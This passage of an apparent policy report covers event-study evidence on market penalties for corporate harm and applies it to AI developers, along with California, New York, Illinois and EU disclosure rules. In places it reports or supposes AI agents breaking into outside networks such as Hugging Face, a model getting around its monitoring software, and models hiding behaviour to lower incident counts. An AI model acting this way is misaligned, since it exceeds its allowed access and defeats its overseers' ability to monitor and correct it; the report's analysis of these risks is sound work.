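The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, normally said nothing until it had finished an investigation, and then published the findings and the penalty together. Investors almost never sued afterwards. Armour and his co-authors began with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies. They dropped 28 cases in which the news had come out early, and 15 in which the compensation was unclear, the company had changed owners or other news came out at the same time. That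 left 40 cases in which the announcement's effect on the share price was unusually easy to isolate.

### Separating legal costs from lost reputation

A share price can fall simply because investors expect the company to pay a fine. To find the reputational loss, researchers subtract what the company has to pay:

reputational loss = fall in value − fines − damages − repair costs

If the developer in the example expects to pay $0.5 billion in fines, $0.3 billion in damages and $0.3 billion to fix its software, its reputational loss is about $1.7 billion. Economists interpret this remainder as the cost of doing business on worse terms. For example, customers may leave or demand lower prices, and lenders may charge more.

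The remainder also includes any errors in the other estimates. If investors expect a $1 billion fine and the researcher subtracts only $0.5 billion, the other $0.5 billion is wrongly counted as lost reputation. The remainder may also include profits the company loses because it has to stop a lucrative practice, even if its customers forgive it completely.

Armour and colleagues tested this second possibility by comparing misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling people unsuitable financial products, with failures that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The remainders did not differ significantly, so lost profits probably did not explain the result.

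### When the victims are investors or customers

Share prices fall most after news of accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that the SEC and the US Justice Department opened against companies between 1978 and 2002. News of the misconduct cut the companies' market value by 38% on average.

Part of that fall only corrected a price that had been too high, since investors had believed false accounts. The economists attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction and 8.8% to expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation. For a company worth $10 billion before the news, these averages would mean:

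- total fall: $3.8 billion
- correction of the false accounts: about $0.9 billion
- legal penalties: about $0.3 billion
- lost reputation: about $2.5 billion

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, so the penalties alone understate what fraud cost the companies. Fines and settlements averaged only $23.5 million per company, and fewer than half of the companies paid any.

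The loss was larger at companies that depended more on informal trust, which supports the idea that damaged business relationships caused it. But the estimates cover only companies that were caught. For each case, the economists also had to add up share price moves across several announcements, and leaks or unrelated news could have distorted the totals.

The British cases avoid most of that problem and support the same conclusion. In 26 of the 40, the victims were the company's own customers or investors. Some companies had sold unsuitable products or run misleading advertisements, and others had told shareholders important news late. Over three days around the announcement, these companies' shares fell by 2.62% more than expected. Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of the companies' value, leaving a reputational loss of 2.31%.

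These percentages are far smaller than those for American accounting fraud. A bank that sold some customers the wrong insurance still has real profits, while a company with false accounts may have none. In both groups, though, legal payments made up less than half of the loss.

### When the victims are strangers

In the other 14 British cases, the misconduct harmed people who did not do business with the company. Four companies had weak controls against money laundering, and seven had failed to report transactions properly. Across the 14 cases, shares rose by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse.

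The regulator fined companies that harmed outsiders an average of 0.19% of their value, compared with 0.13% for companies that harmed customers or investors. So smaller fines do not explain the difference in share prices between the two groups.

In theory, a customer who learns that a bank cheated other customers has reason to worry about her own money. If she learns instead that the bank failed to report its trades, she may disapprove, but the bank's service to her is no worse, so investors have little reason to expect her to leave.

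However, there were only fourteen cases, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way, so the true average could still be a noticeable fall. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but this does not show that harm to outsiders never damages a company's reputation. The cases were also mild, and none resembled a pandemic or a month without electricity.

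Pollution cases offer a larger sample and involve more serious harm. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. Companies that faced larger penalties lost more value.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, published by the asset manager Mirova, summarizes economists' research on 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Over two days, shares fell by an average of 1.69% after first reports of an allegation and 1.58% after formal charges. The size of the fall depended on the eventual fine or damages, but not on the type of harm.

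For 148 of the violations, the economists could also compare the fall in share value with the company's legal penalties. The penalties averaged 2.26% of market value, while the average fall was only 0.62%. A likely explanation is that some cases first appeared in the newspaper at the settlement, when many investors already expected a penalty. Without those cases, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but that share was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

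Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the original result and then applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after these violations, even though investors were paying more attention to the environment, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant.

The table brings the main results together. The row on explosions refers to research by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, discussed below.

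| Conduct or event | Cases | Abnormal change in share value | Legal payments | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud, US | 585 | −38% | 8.8% of the fall | 66.6% of the fall |
| Harm to customers or investors, UK | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% of company value | 2.31% of company value |
| Harm to outsiders, UK | 14 | +0.24%, not significant | 0.19% of company value | None detected |
| Environmental violations, US | 478, with penalties known for 148 | −1.69% after first allegations | 2.26% of company value | Not significant |
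| Chemical plant explosions, worldwide | 64 | −1.3% | Not separated | Not separated |

### Deadly explosions

Accidents that kill people could be an exception. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. More than half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic chemicals. The companies lost 1.3% of their value over two days, or $306 million on average.

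Investors seemed to respond to how much harm the company had done, as worse accidents led to bigger losses. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of about $164 million in market value over three days, and a toxic release with about $1 billion more.

This contradicts the pollution results less clearly than it might seem to. An explosion also destroys the company's own plant, interrupts its sales and often kills its own workers. Insurance covers much of the property damage, but a company with many casualties can expect higher premiums, tougher inspections and lawsuits. The casualty count combines workers with neighbours, so it cannot show whether investors care about strangers.

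The toxic releases are better evidence because poisonous gas often drifts beyond the plant. Average legal costs for environmental violations in the United States were about $106 million, roughly a tenth of the extra $1 billion in market value that companies lost after a toxic release. But a toxic explosion would normally lead to higher legal costs than an ordinary violation. The $1 billion estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from $190 million to $1.82 billion. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna say further evidence is needed on whether expected penalties explain the extra loss.

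Companies' share prices fell more after an accident if they had had more accidents in the past. Investors may see a first accident as bad luck but start to blame management after several. The share price of an AI developer with a clean record might therefore fall only slightly after its first serious accident, even if the accident revealed a dangerous weakness.

The figure of $164 million per casualty is not a reliable guide to a catastrophe. The explosions in the sample caused only 2.6 deaths and serious injuries on average, so they provide little evidence of how share prices would respond to thousands. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. At $164 million per casualty, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose its entire value after about 9,100 casualties, and its shareholders could lose no more even if millions died.

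In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. One study that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite found that Union Carbide's value fell by 27% in a month, from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion. If 2,000 people died, the loss was $500,000 per death, or around $1 million in 2005 dollars, which is less than a hundredth of the figure from the later explosions. Most counts are well above 2,000, which would make the loss per death even smaller.

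Although one disaster cannot establish a general rule, this one fits the view that investors respond to how much they expect the company to pay. That amount was lower for poor victims abroad than it would have been for the same number of Americans.

### When rivals' shares fall too

An accident at one company can also lower its competitors' share prices. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to research that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna summarize, the plant's owner lost about 45% of its share value over March and April, after adjusting for market movements. Among other electric companies, abnormal returns over 30 trading days averaged −7.2% for those that relied heavily on nuclear power, −5.7% for those that used a little and −1.0% for those that used none.

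Shares in companies whose reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the damaged reactor, fell 6.9%, no more than shares in other companies that relied heavily on nuclear power. Investors seem to have expected new rules or public opposition to affect nuclear power in general. If they had been worried mainly about one faulty design, shares in Babcock & Wilcox's customers should have fallen further.

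Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious AI accident could have the same effect. This gives developers a financial reason to want their rivals to be careful. It also weakens the reward for being careful themselves, since a developer with excellent safeguards could lose nearly as much as those that shared the weakness behind the accident.

An event study can miss the effect of a scare that hits all AI shares. If those shares make up a large part of the market index, the scare also lowers the expected return. Researchers would need to compare AI developers with companies that have little to do with AI.

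### Why fines matter more when strangers are the victims

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could save $5 billion by skipping a safeguard, with a 20% chance that outsiders would find out. The British averages give a rough idea of how much it could matter who the victims are.

If the missing safeguard protected customers, discovery would cut the company's value by 2.62%, or $39.3 billion. The expected loss would be $7.9 billion, so shareholders should want the safeguard. If it protected outsiders, the company might lose only the average fine, which is 0.19% of its value, or $2.9 billion. The expected loss would then be about $0.6 billion, and shareholders would save money by skipping the safeguard.

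These percentages come mostly from banks and insurers and would not apply exactly to AI. But the example explains why a column on the British research in VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, argued that penalties should be much greater for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors. When a company harms outsiders, the fine has to provide nearly all of the punishment, without the added fall in share price that follows when a company cheats its customers.

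In the period Armour and colleagues studied, companies paid less in total for harming outsiders than for harming their own customers or investors. The fines for harming outsiders were slightly higher, but nobody ordered the companies to pay compensation. The column notes that banks later paid far larger penalties for manipulating interest rates and currency markets, so regulators may have recognized the problem.

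### What a few days of trading can miss

Investors may not understand an accident within three days, because lawyers need time to work out who is liable and doctors may not know how many people are ill. For the chemical explosions, the difference in share-price losses between accidents with and without toxic releases grew over time. After six months, a toxic release was associated with an additional loss of 12%, after controlling for other features of the accident.

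Research on the *Exxon Valdez*, the oil tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989, shows the same pattern. Two studies cited by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna put Exxon's abnormal loss at about 9% after three weeks and 20% after 120 days. A study of only the first two days would have shown a much weaker market response.

But longer windows are less reliable, because more unrelated events affect the share price. If a share typically moves 1.5% a day relative to the market, it will typically move about 16% over 120 trading days, so a 12% loss at one company would be unremarkable. Even the average six-month loss across all 64 explosions was not statistically significant, although the differences between types of accident were.

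Noise also matters over short periods. About three-quarters of the companies in the explosion study had negative abnormal returns, but only 10 of the 64 falls were statistically significant on their own. One of the two deadliest accidents, at a chemical plant in Toulouse, killed 30 people on 21 September 2001. Markets were still in turmoil after the attacks of 11 September, so nobody could be sure how the owner's shares would have moved without the accident.

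Event studies also measure only how prices respond to surprises. If investors already expect a developer to have a serious accident every few years, they will have paid less for its shares, and the next accident may hardly move the price. In the British cases, larger companies had smaller reputational losses as a percentage of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. A small reaction can therefore mean either that investors don't care about the danger or that they had already allowed for it in the price.

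### Applying the method to AI incidents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time of the 2026 break-ins. Investors in listed companies that owned part of a developer had only a small exposure. A company worth $2.5 trillion that owned 14.7% of Anthropic, the stake that Amazon holds, would lose about $15 billion, or 0.6% of its value, if news of a break-in cut Anthropic's value from $1.1 trillion to $1 trillion. Its shares could easily move that much on an ordinary day.

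Choosing which dates to study would also be difficult. News about the attack on Hugging Face came out in stages between mid-July and late August, so measuring returns around only the first disclosure would miss any reaction to later findings. Adding up returns around every announcement, as Karpoff and colleagues did for accounting fraud, would include more of the effects of unrelated news.

Researchers can study Anthropic's own shares now that it is listed, but they will not have a 260-day record of ordinary trading until about December 2027. They could use a shorter record, or subtract the market's return from Anthropic's, as Armour and colleagues did to check their results. Either approach is less precise for a new company when it is still unclear how its shares move with the market.

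If Anthropic's shares typically moved 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, they would typically move about 5.2% over three days. A single incident would have to move the price by more than about 10% over those three days, or roughly $150 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, before a researcher could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. A reaction of $50 billion, larger than any fine a developer has paid, could not be distinguished from the shares' ordinary movements. With 40 similar incidents, the average reaction would only have to exceed about 1.6%.

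Safety news often comes out with business news. Investors learn about worrying test results in Anthropic's system cards the same day they learn what a new model can do. If the shares rise 3%, investors may have ignored the test results, or the results may have lowered the price by two percentage points while the new abilities raised it by five. Armour and colleagues excluded cases with other company news within a day of the announcement, but a study of system cards that did the same would have few cases left.

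Industry news can also make an incident appear to have lowered a company's share price more than it did. If a developer had disclosed an incident during the fall in technology shares in late October 2026, its shares would probably have done worse than the market as a whole even if no investor cared about the incident. Comparing its shares with those of other technology companies would help, unless the incident had lowered those shares too.

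### Who counts as a stranger to an AI developer

The earlier research suggests that investors would react most to incidents that hurt a developer's customers. If a coding agent deleted a bank's records, other banks might cancel their contracts. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, few of the victims would be customers, so most of the fall in the share price would probably come from expected lawsuits and new laws.

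But harm to strangers is harder to separate from risk to customers with AI agents than it was with money laundering. A bank with weak controls on criminals may still look after an honest customer's savings well. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network during a test, however, may do something similar inside a customer's network. If customers left because they feared for their own systems, the developer would suffer a reputational loss even though the victims were outsiders.

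Employees are trading partners too. A developer depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs, and some of them care a great deal about risks to the public. If a safety scandal led 50 of them to leave, investors might expect the developer's future models to be worse. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for such reasons, but one departure would hardly change the company's value.

Both effects depend on customers and employees finding out. They would also be weak for dangers that ordinary use does not reveal. A company that uses a model to write software would notice if the model started deleting files, but it would have no reason to notice that the model could help design a virus, and the model would be just as useful to it.

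### Reading a price move after a pause

Investors can also react when a developer delays a model for safety reasons. If the share price falls, part of the fall may be a response to bad news about the model rather than to the developer's caution.

Suppose a company's shares fall 6% more than expected after it announces a three-month pause. If investors require a return of 8% a year and every future profit arrives three months late, the delay lowers the company's value by about 1.9%, which is less than a third of the fall. Investors might also think the pause will last longer, that customers will switch to a rival, or that the problem behind it is worse than the company has admitted.

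A delay may cost a developer such as Anthropic more than 1.9%, because it has to keep paying for computing power it has already ordered.

Other companies' share prices can help explain why a developer's shares moved. If a listed rival's shares rise when a developer pauses, investors probably expect the rival to win customers, but if they fall, investors may expect regulators to slow the whole industry. Chipmakers sell to all developers but do not release the models, so a fall in their shares would suggest that investors expect developers to buy less computing power. For an unlisted developer such as OpenAI, only these other companies' share prices are available.

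Calls for a slower pace are even harder to study, because they may not lead to anything. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a one-year delay in all future profits would lower a company's value by about 7.4%. If an executive's essay raised the chance of such a delay by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.74%, which is too small to detect in one day's trading. A flat share price after such an essay therefore could not show that investors would accept a slowdown, because they might strongly oppose one but think it unlikely.

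## Disclosure rules triggered by harm, and whether they make firms safer

Share prices often fall little when a company harms strangers, and SEC rules cover such harm only if it matters to investors. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that instead require developers to disclose certain dangers based on how many people they could kill or how much damage they could do, regardless of the effect on the developer's shares. The EU has similar rules for the most capable models. These rules apply to both private and listed companies, so they cover both OpenAI and Anthropic.

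### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies.

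The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
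- escape the control of its developer or user

The law does not define "material", but it applies the word to deaths and damage. A developer's lawyers therefore can't dismiss a danger as immaterial just because investors would not care about it.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic capabilities, what precautions it takes and how it manages models that only its own staff use. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

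Investors can read all of this and could notice if a developer relaxed its conditions for releasing a model. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer can write a weak framework and comply with it fully. It can also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. About every three months, large developers send the office a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessments of their internal models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report that combines the details of incidents and leaves out names.

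The table applies SB 53 to the three hypothetical events used earlier to test the SEC's rules.

| Event at a large developer | What it must publish | What it must tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails a safety evaluation by giving usable instructions for a dangerous virus | A summary of the result, if it releases the model | A summary, if its assessment finds a danger from internal use |
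| A model gets around its monitoring software | Nothing at the time | A report within 15 days, if the model used deception outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| An AI agent reaches an outside network, but staff stop it | Nothing | Usually nothing |

SB 53 covers the failed evaluation much better than the SEC's rules do, because a developer that releases the model can't omit the result by arguing that investors would not care. The law does little about near misses, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has already come about. The fourth is the kind of deception described in the table.

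The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have met any of the first three definitions. The fourth has an exception for tests, but it might not have applied because OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking skill, not deception. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one.

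SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general can sue over such a statement even if no investor lost money, which private shareholders cannot do. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

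The law's protections for employees may do more. Staff who work on critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general without alleging that the company deceived investors. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly. A director who received such a report would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned the board. However, SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward like the SEC's.

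### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced most of its text. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses almost the same definitions as California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

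New York gives developers less time than California does to report a critical safety incident. They must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, keep them confidential, and publish combined, anonymous information each year starting in 2028. New York also requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

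The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

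The audit checks whether a developer did what it promised. If its framework promises monthly retests of its models, the auditor can report that it retested them only twice in a year. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether monthly tests are enough to prevent a catastrophe. State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted report, so a developer may be able to keep some of the auditor's findings from everyone outside the company.

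*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate in all three states. The definitions support the second view. A developer that met the 72-hour deadline and passed the Illinois audit would have little more to do to comply with California's law.

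### Europe's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The risks include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the act by other means.

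Most of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, developers that sign the safety chapter must send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

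Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, they then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists major cyberattacks and model theft as serious incidents, alongside deaths and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the European definition better than the American ones, because the European definition can apply even when nobody is hurt.

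The penalties are also larger. The Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion in revenue a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

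| Rules | What the public and investors see | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments when a model is released; anonymous yearly report on incidents from 2027 | Individual incident reports; summaries of danger from internal models |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with the yearly report from 2028 | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, with the framework and a redacted audit report from 2028 and the yearly report from 2029 | The same |
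| EU code, safety chapter | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incident reports |

So investors can learn about a developer's stated policies and test results, but they can learn about individual failures only if the company or someone else makes them public.

These documents could still help investors in court. A framework contains promises that shareholders can check, and breaking one could make the company's statements to investors misleading. A confidential incident report also creates a dated record of what the company knew. If shareholders got far enough in a fraud suit to demand internal documents, they could ask for the company's copy.

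### What $1 billion means to an investor

An accident that does $1 billion of damage meets the property threshold in all three states. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, the same sum is:

$1 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion = 0.067% of its value

Even if the developer had to pay for all the damage, the effect on its share price would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements. By the earlier estimate, an event study could detect the reaction to a single incident only if that reaction were about 150 times as large.

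The 50-death threshold gives a similar result. If shareholders lost $164 million per casualty, as they did in the chemical explosions, 50 deaths would cost them $8.2 billion, or 0.55% of the developer's value. That rate is only a rough guide.

The state thresholds are fixed amounts, while materiality to investors depends partly on the size of the company. A $1 billion loss is 10% of the value of a developer worth $10 billion, but 1% for one worth $100 billion. As a developer becomes more valuable, it can do more damage before the direct cost matters to its shareholders.

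Investors might still treat a $1 billion accident as material if they expected it to bring new regulation or drive customers away. SEC staff also warn companies against relying on percentages alone to judge materiality. The statutes avoid these questions because their requirements don't depend on how the accident would affect the developer's value.

A loss can also be important to shareholders without counting towards the $1 billion, because all three states say that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. For example, if an AI agent spread a false rumour that cut a listed company's market value by $50 billion and did no other harm, none of that loss would count.

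### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Disclosure rules improve safety only if they change someone's behavior. The best test comes from mining, where the safety information was already public. After the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, Congress added a mine-safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Listed companies that own American mines must include their safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector issues an imminent-danger order, they must also file a Form 8-K within four business days.

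The federal mine safety agency had been publishing the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, but an investor who wanted a company's full record had to piece it together mine by mine. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, working paper 2016, final version 2017) studied what happened when 151 listed companies had to include the records in their filings.

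They compared the change at mines owned by those companies with the change at other mines, which did not have to follow the rule:

effect = change at listed companies' mines − change at other mines

For example, if violations fell by 20 at the first group of mines and by 10 at the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10. The subtraction removes industry-wide improvements, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

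At the listed companies' mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. The fall in injuries matters more, since violations could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient. The added safety meant that workers at coal mines produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law in the same way, and they had followed similar trends in the decade before the Dodd-Frank rule.

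Investors probably caused part of the improvement. Share prices fell 0.41% on average after a company filed a Form 8-K about an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment sold the most. Investors reacted more strongly to violations disclosed in a Form 8-K than to those posted only on the regulator's website. The regulator already had all the information, so the improvement can't have come from inspectors learning something new. Managers may also have acted because they did not want to sign a report that listed their violations.

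This suggests that moving safety information into an AI developer's annual report could change its conduct, even if the information was already available elsewhere. Fund managers might pay more attention to a summary of a failed test in a 10-K than on page 150 of a system card. But the people hurt in mines were mostly the company's own workers, whose injuries cost it money and stopped production, so the study does not show that investors would react the same way to dangers to people outside the company.

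### Toxic releases and carbon emissions

Pollution is a closer comparison because it affects people outside the company. In 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal, Congress passed a law that made American factories report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released. The Environmental Protection Agency first published these figures, called the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

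James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day its emissions figures came out. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions.

In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most when the figures appeared. These companies later cut their emissions more than others in the same industries. Investors' reaction may have pushed managers to act, but the finding does not prove it. The worst polluters may have had the cheapest improvements left to make, or have faced more pressure from neighbours and local officials, who saw the figures at the same time.

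Some managers acted before investors reacted. In 1988, a year before the release figures were public, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. Companies had never had to add up their releases before, and the totals shocked some managers.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade. This drop overstates the effect of publicity, because new pollution laws came into force during the same period and some factories changed how they estimated their emissions.

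The evidence on British carbon reporting is more recent and has a better comparison group. Since 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on a main stock market have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and four co-authors (2021) compared them with companies elsewhere in Europe, using emissions from individual plants, which the EU's carbon market recorded for both groups before and after the rule. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

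Plants in both groups paid for carbon under the same European scheme, so its price does not explain the difference. Britain began charging power stations extra for carbon in 2013, which could have lowered emissions at electricity companies but would have had much less effect on cement makers, for example. As with the mines, regulators already had the plant figures. The source of the pressure on companies is less clear. It may have come from investors, or managers may have started comparing their totals with their competitors'.

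Customer pressure is the explanation with the least support in this research. Few people know which mine their coal came from or which factory made the chemicals in their paint.

### What these records have that AI safety lacks

In each case, someone could count the harm regularly and compare one company with another.

| Record | Unit | How often | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Violations and injuries | At least two inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground ones | Inspectors record violations; mines report injuries |
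| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Every year | The factories |
| Carbon emissions | Tonnes | Every year | The companies, with outside checks on the plants in the study |
| Catastrophic AI risk | No agreed unit | No catastrophe so far | The developers, and any outsiders they allow to test |

A mining company that improves its safety can show investors fewer injuries within a year or two. An AI developer that reduces the risk of a catastrophe may have nothing to show for it. Suppose that one developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and another has spent heavily to halve its chance to 0.5%. The chances that each gets through ten years without one are:

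- 1% a year: 0.99^10 = 90.4%
- 0.5% a year: 0.995^10 = 95.1%

After ten years, both would probably have clean records, so investors could not tell which one had spent the money.

Developers could instead publish counts of more frequent events, such as how many times per million tasks an agent connects outside its authorized network. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that these events are common enough to count. But nobody can yet check whether fewer unauthorized connections mean a lower chance of catastrophe, whereas researchers could check whether fewer violations at a mine meant fewer injuries. The count could also fall while a model becomes more dangerous, if the model hides its behaviour.

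Published incident counts can also reward developers for poor monitoring, because they will discover fewer incidents than careful developers do. Both the American laws and the European code depend heavily on what developers discover for themselves. Mining companies can't lower their violation counts this way, because federal inspections are mandatory. An auditor in Illinois could partly fill the inspectors' role by criticizing a developer's monitoring, but only if the developer's framework had promised better monitoring.

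Confidential reports reduce this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses to a system run by NASA, and airlines and regulators learn from the reports without anyone publishing the pilots' names. A developer might tell officials about an embarrassing failure if it knew its rivals and shareholders would not find out. The officials could then warn other developers about the weakness.

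Confidentiality also stops investors from marking down a developer's shares after an incident, a response that probably helped make mines safer. If California's first yearly report gives only an industry total, such as 12 critical incidents, investors might think less of the whole industry but would have no reason to prefer the most careful company.

Publishing each company's incident count under its name would fix this only if regulators also broadened the definition of an incident. Under the current American definitions, most developers would probably report zero in most years.

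## Shareholder votes and engagement on AI risk

Shareholders who learn of a danger can ask the company to deal with it, through a proposal at the annual meeting or in private talks with management. Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have voted on AI proposals every year since 2024, and average support has fallen each year.

### From filing to vote

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote beforehand by returning a proxy card with instructions for how the company's representatives should vote their shares. The company sends the card with a proxy statement describing each item up for a vote. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder put a proposal into these documents at the company's expense. The SEC adopted the rule in 1942 because it thought a company would mislead shareholders by leaving out a proposal that management knew was coming, according to the Congressional Research Service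 (2026).

A proposal goes through these steps:

1. A shareholder sends the company a text of up to 500 words, usually at least four months before the proxy statement comes out. Under the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), she must have held $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.
2. The company decides whether to print it. Gensler (2022), in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*, counts 13 grounds for leaving a proposal out, such as that the company has already done what it asks.
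3. The two sides may negotiate. If the company agrees to enough of the request, the shareholder withdraws the proposal.
4. Otherwise the company prints it with the board's reply, which nearly always recommends a vote against.
5. Shareholders vote, and the company publishes the result within four business days.

Most shareholder proposals are advisory. State law makes the board responsible for running the company, so a binding proposal could be improper. A note to Rule 14a-8 treats most proposals phrased as requests as proper under state law, according to the law firm Fenwick. A board can therefore ignore an advisory proposal that wins 60% of the vote, although its directors may lose support at the next election.

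### What shareholders asked about AI

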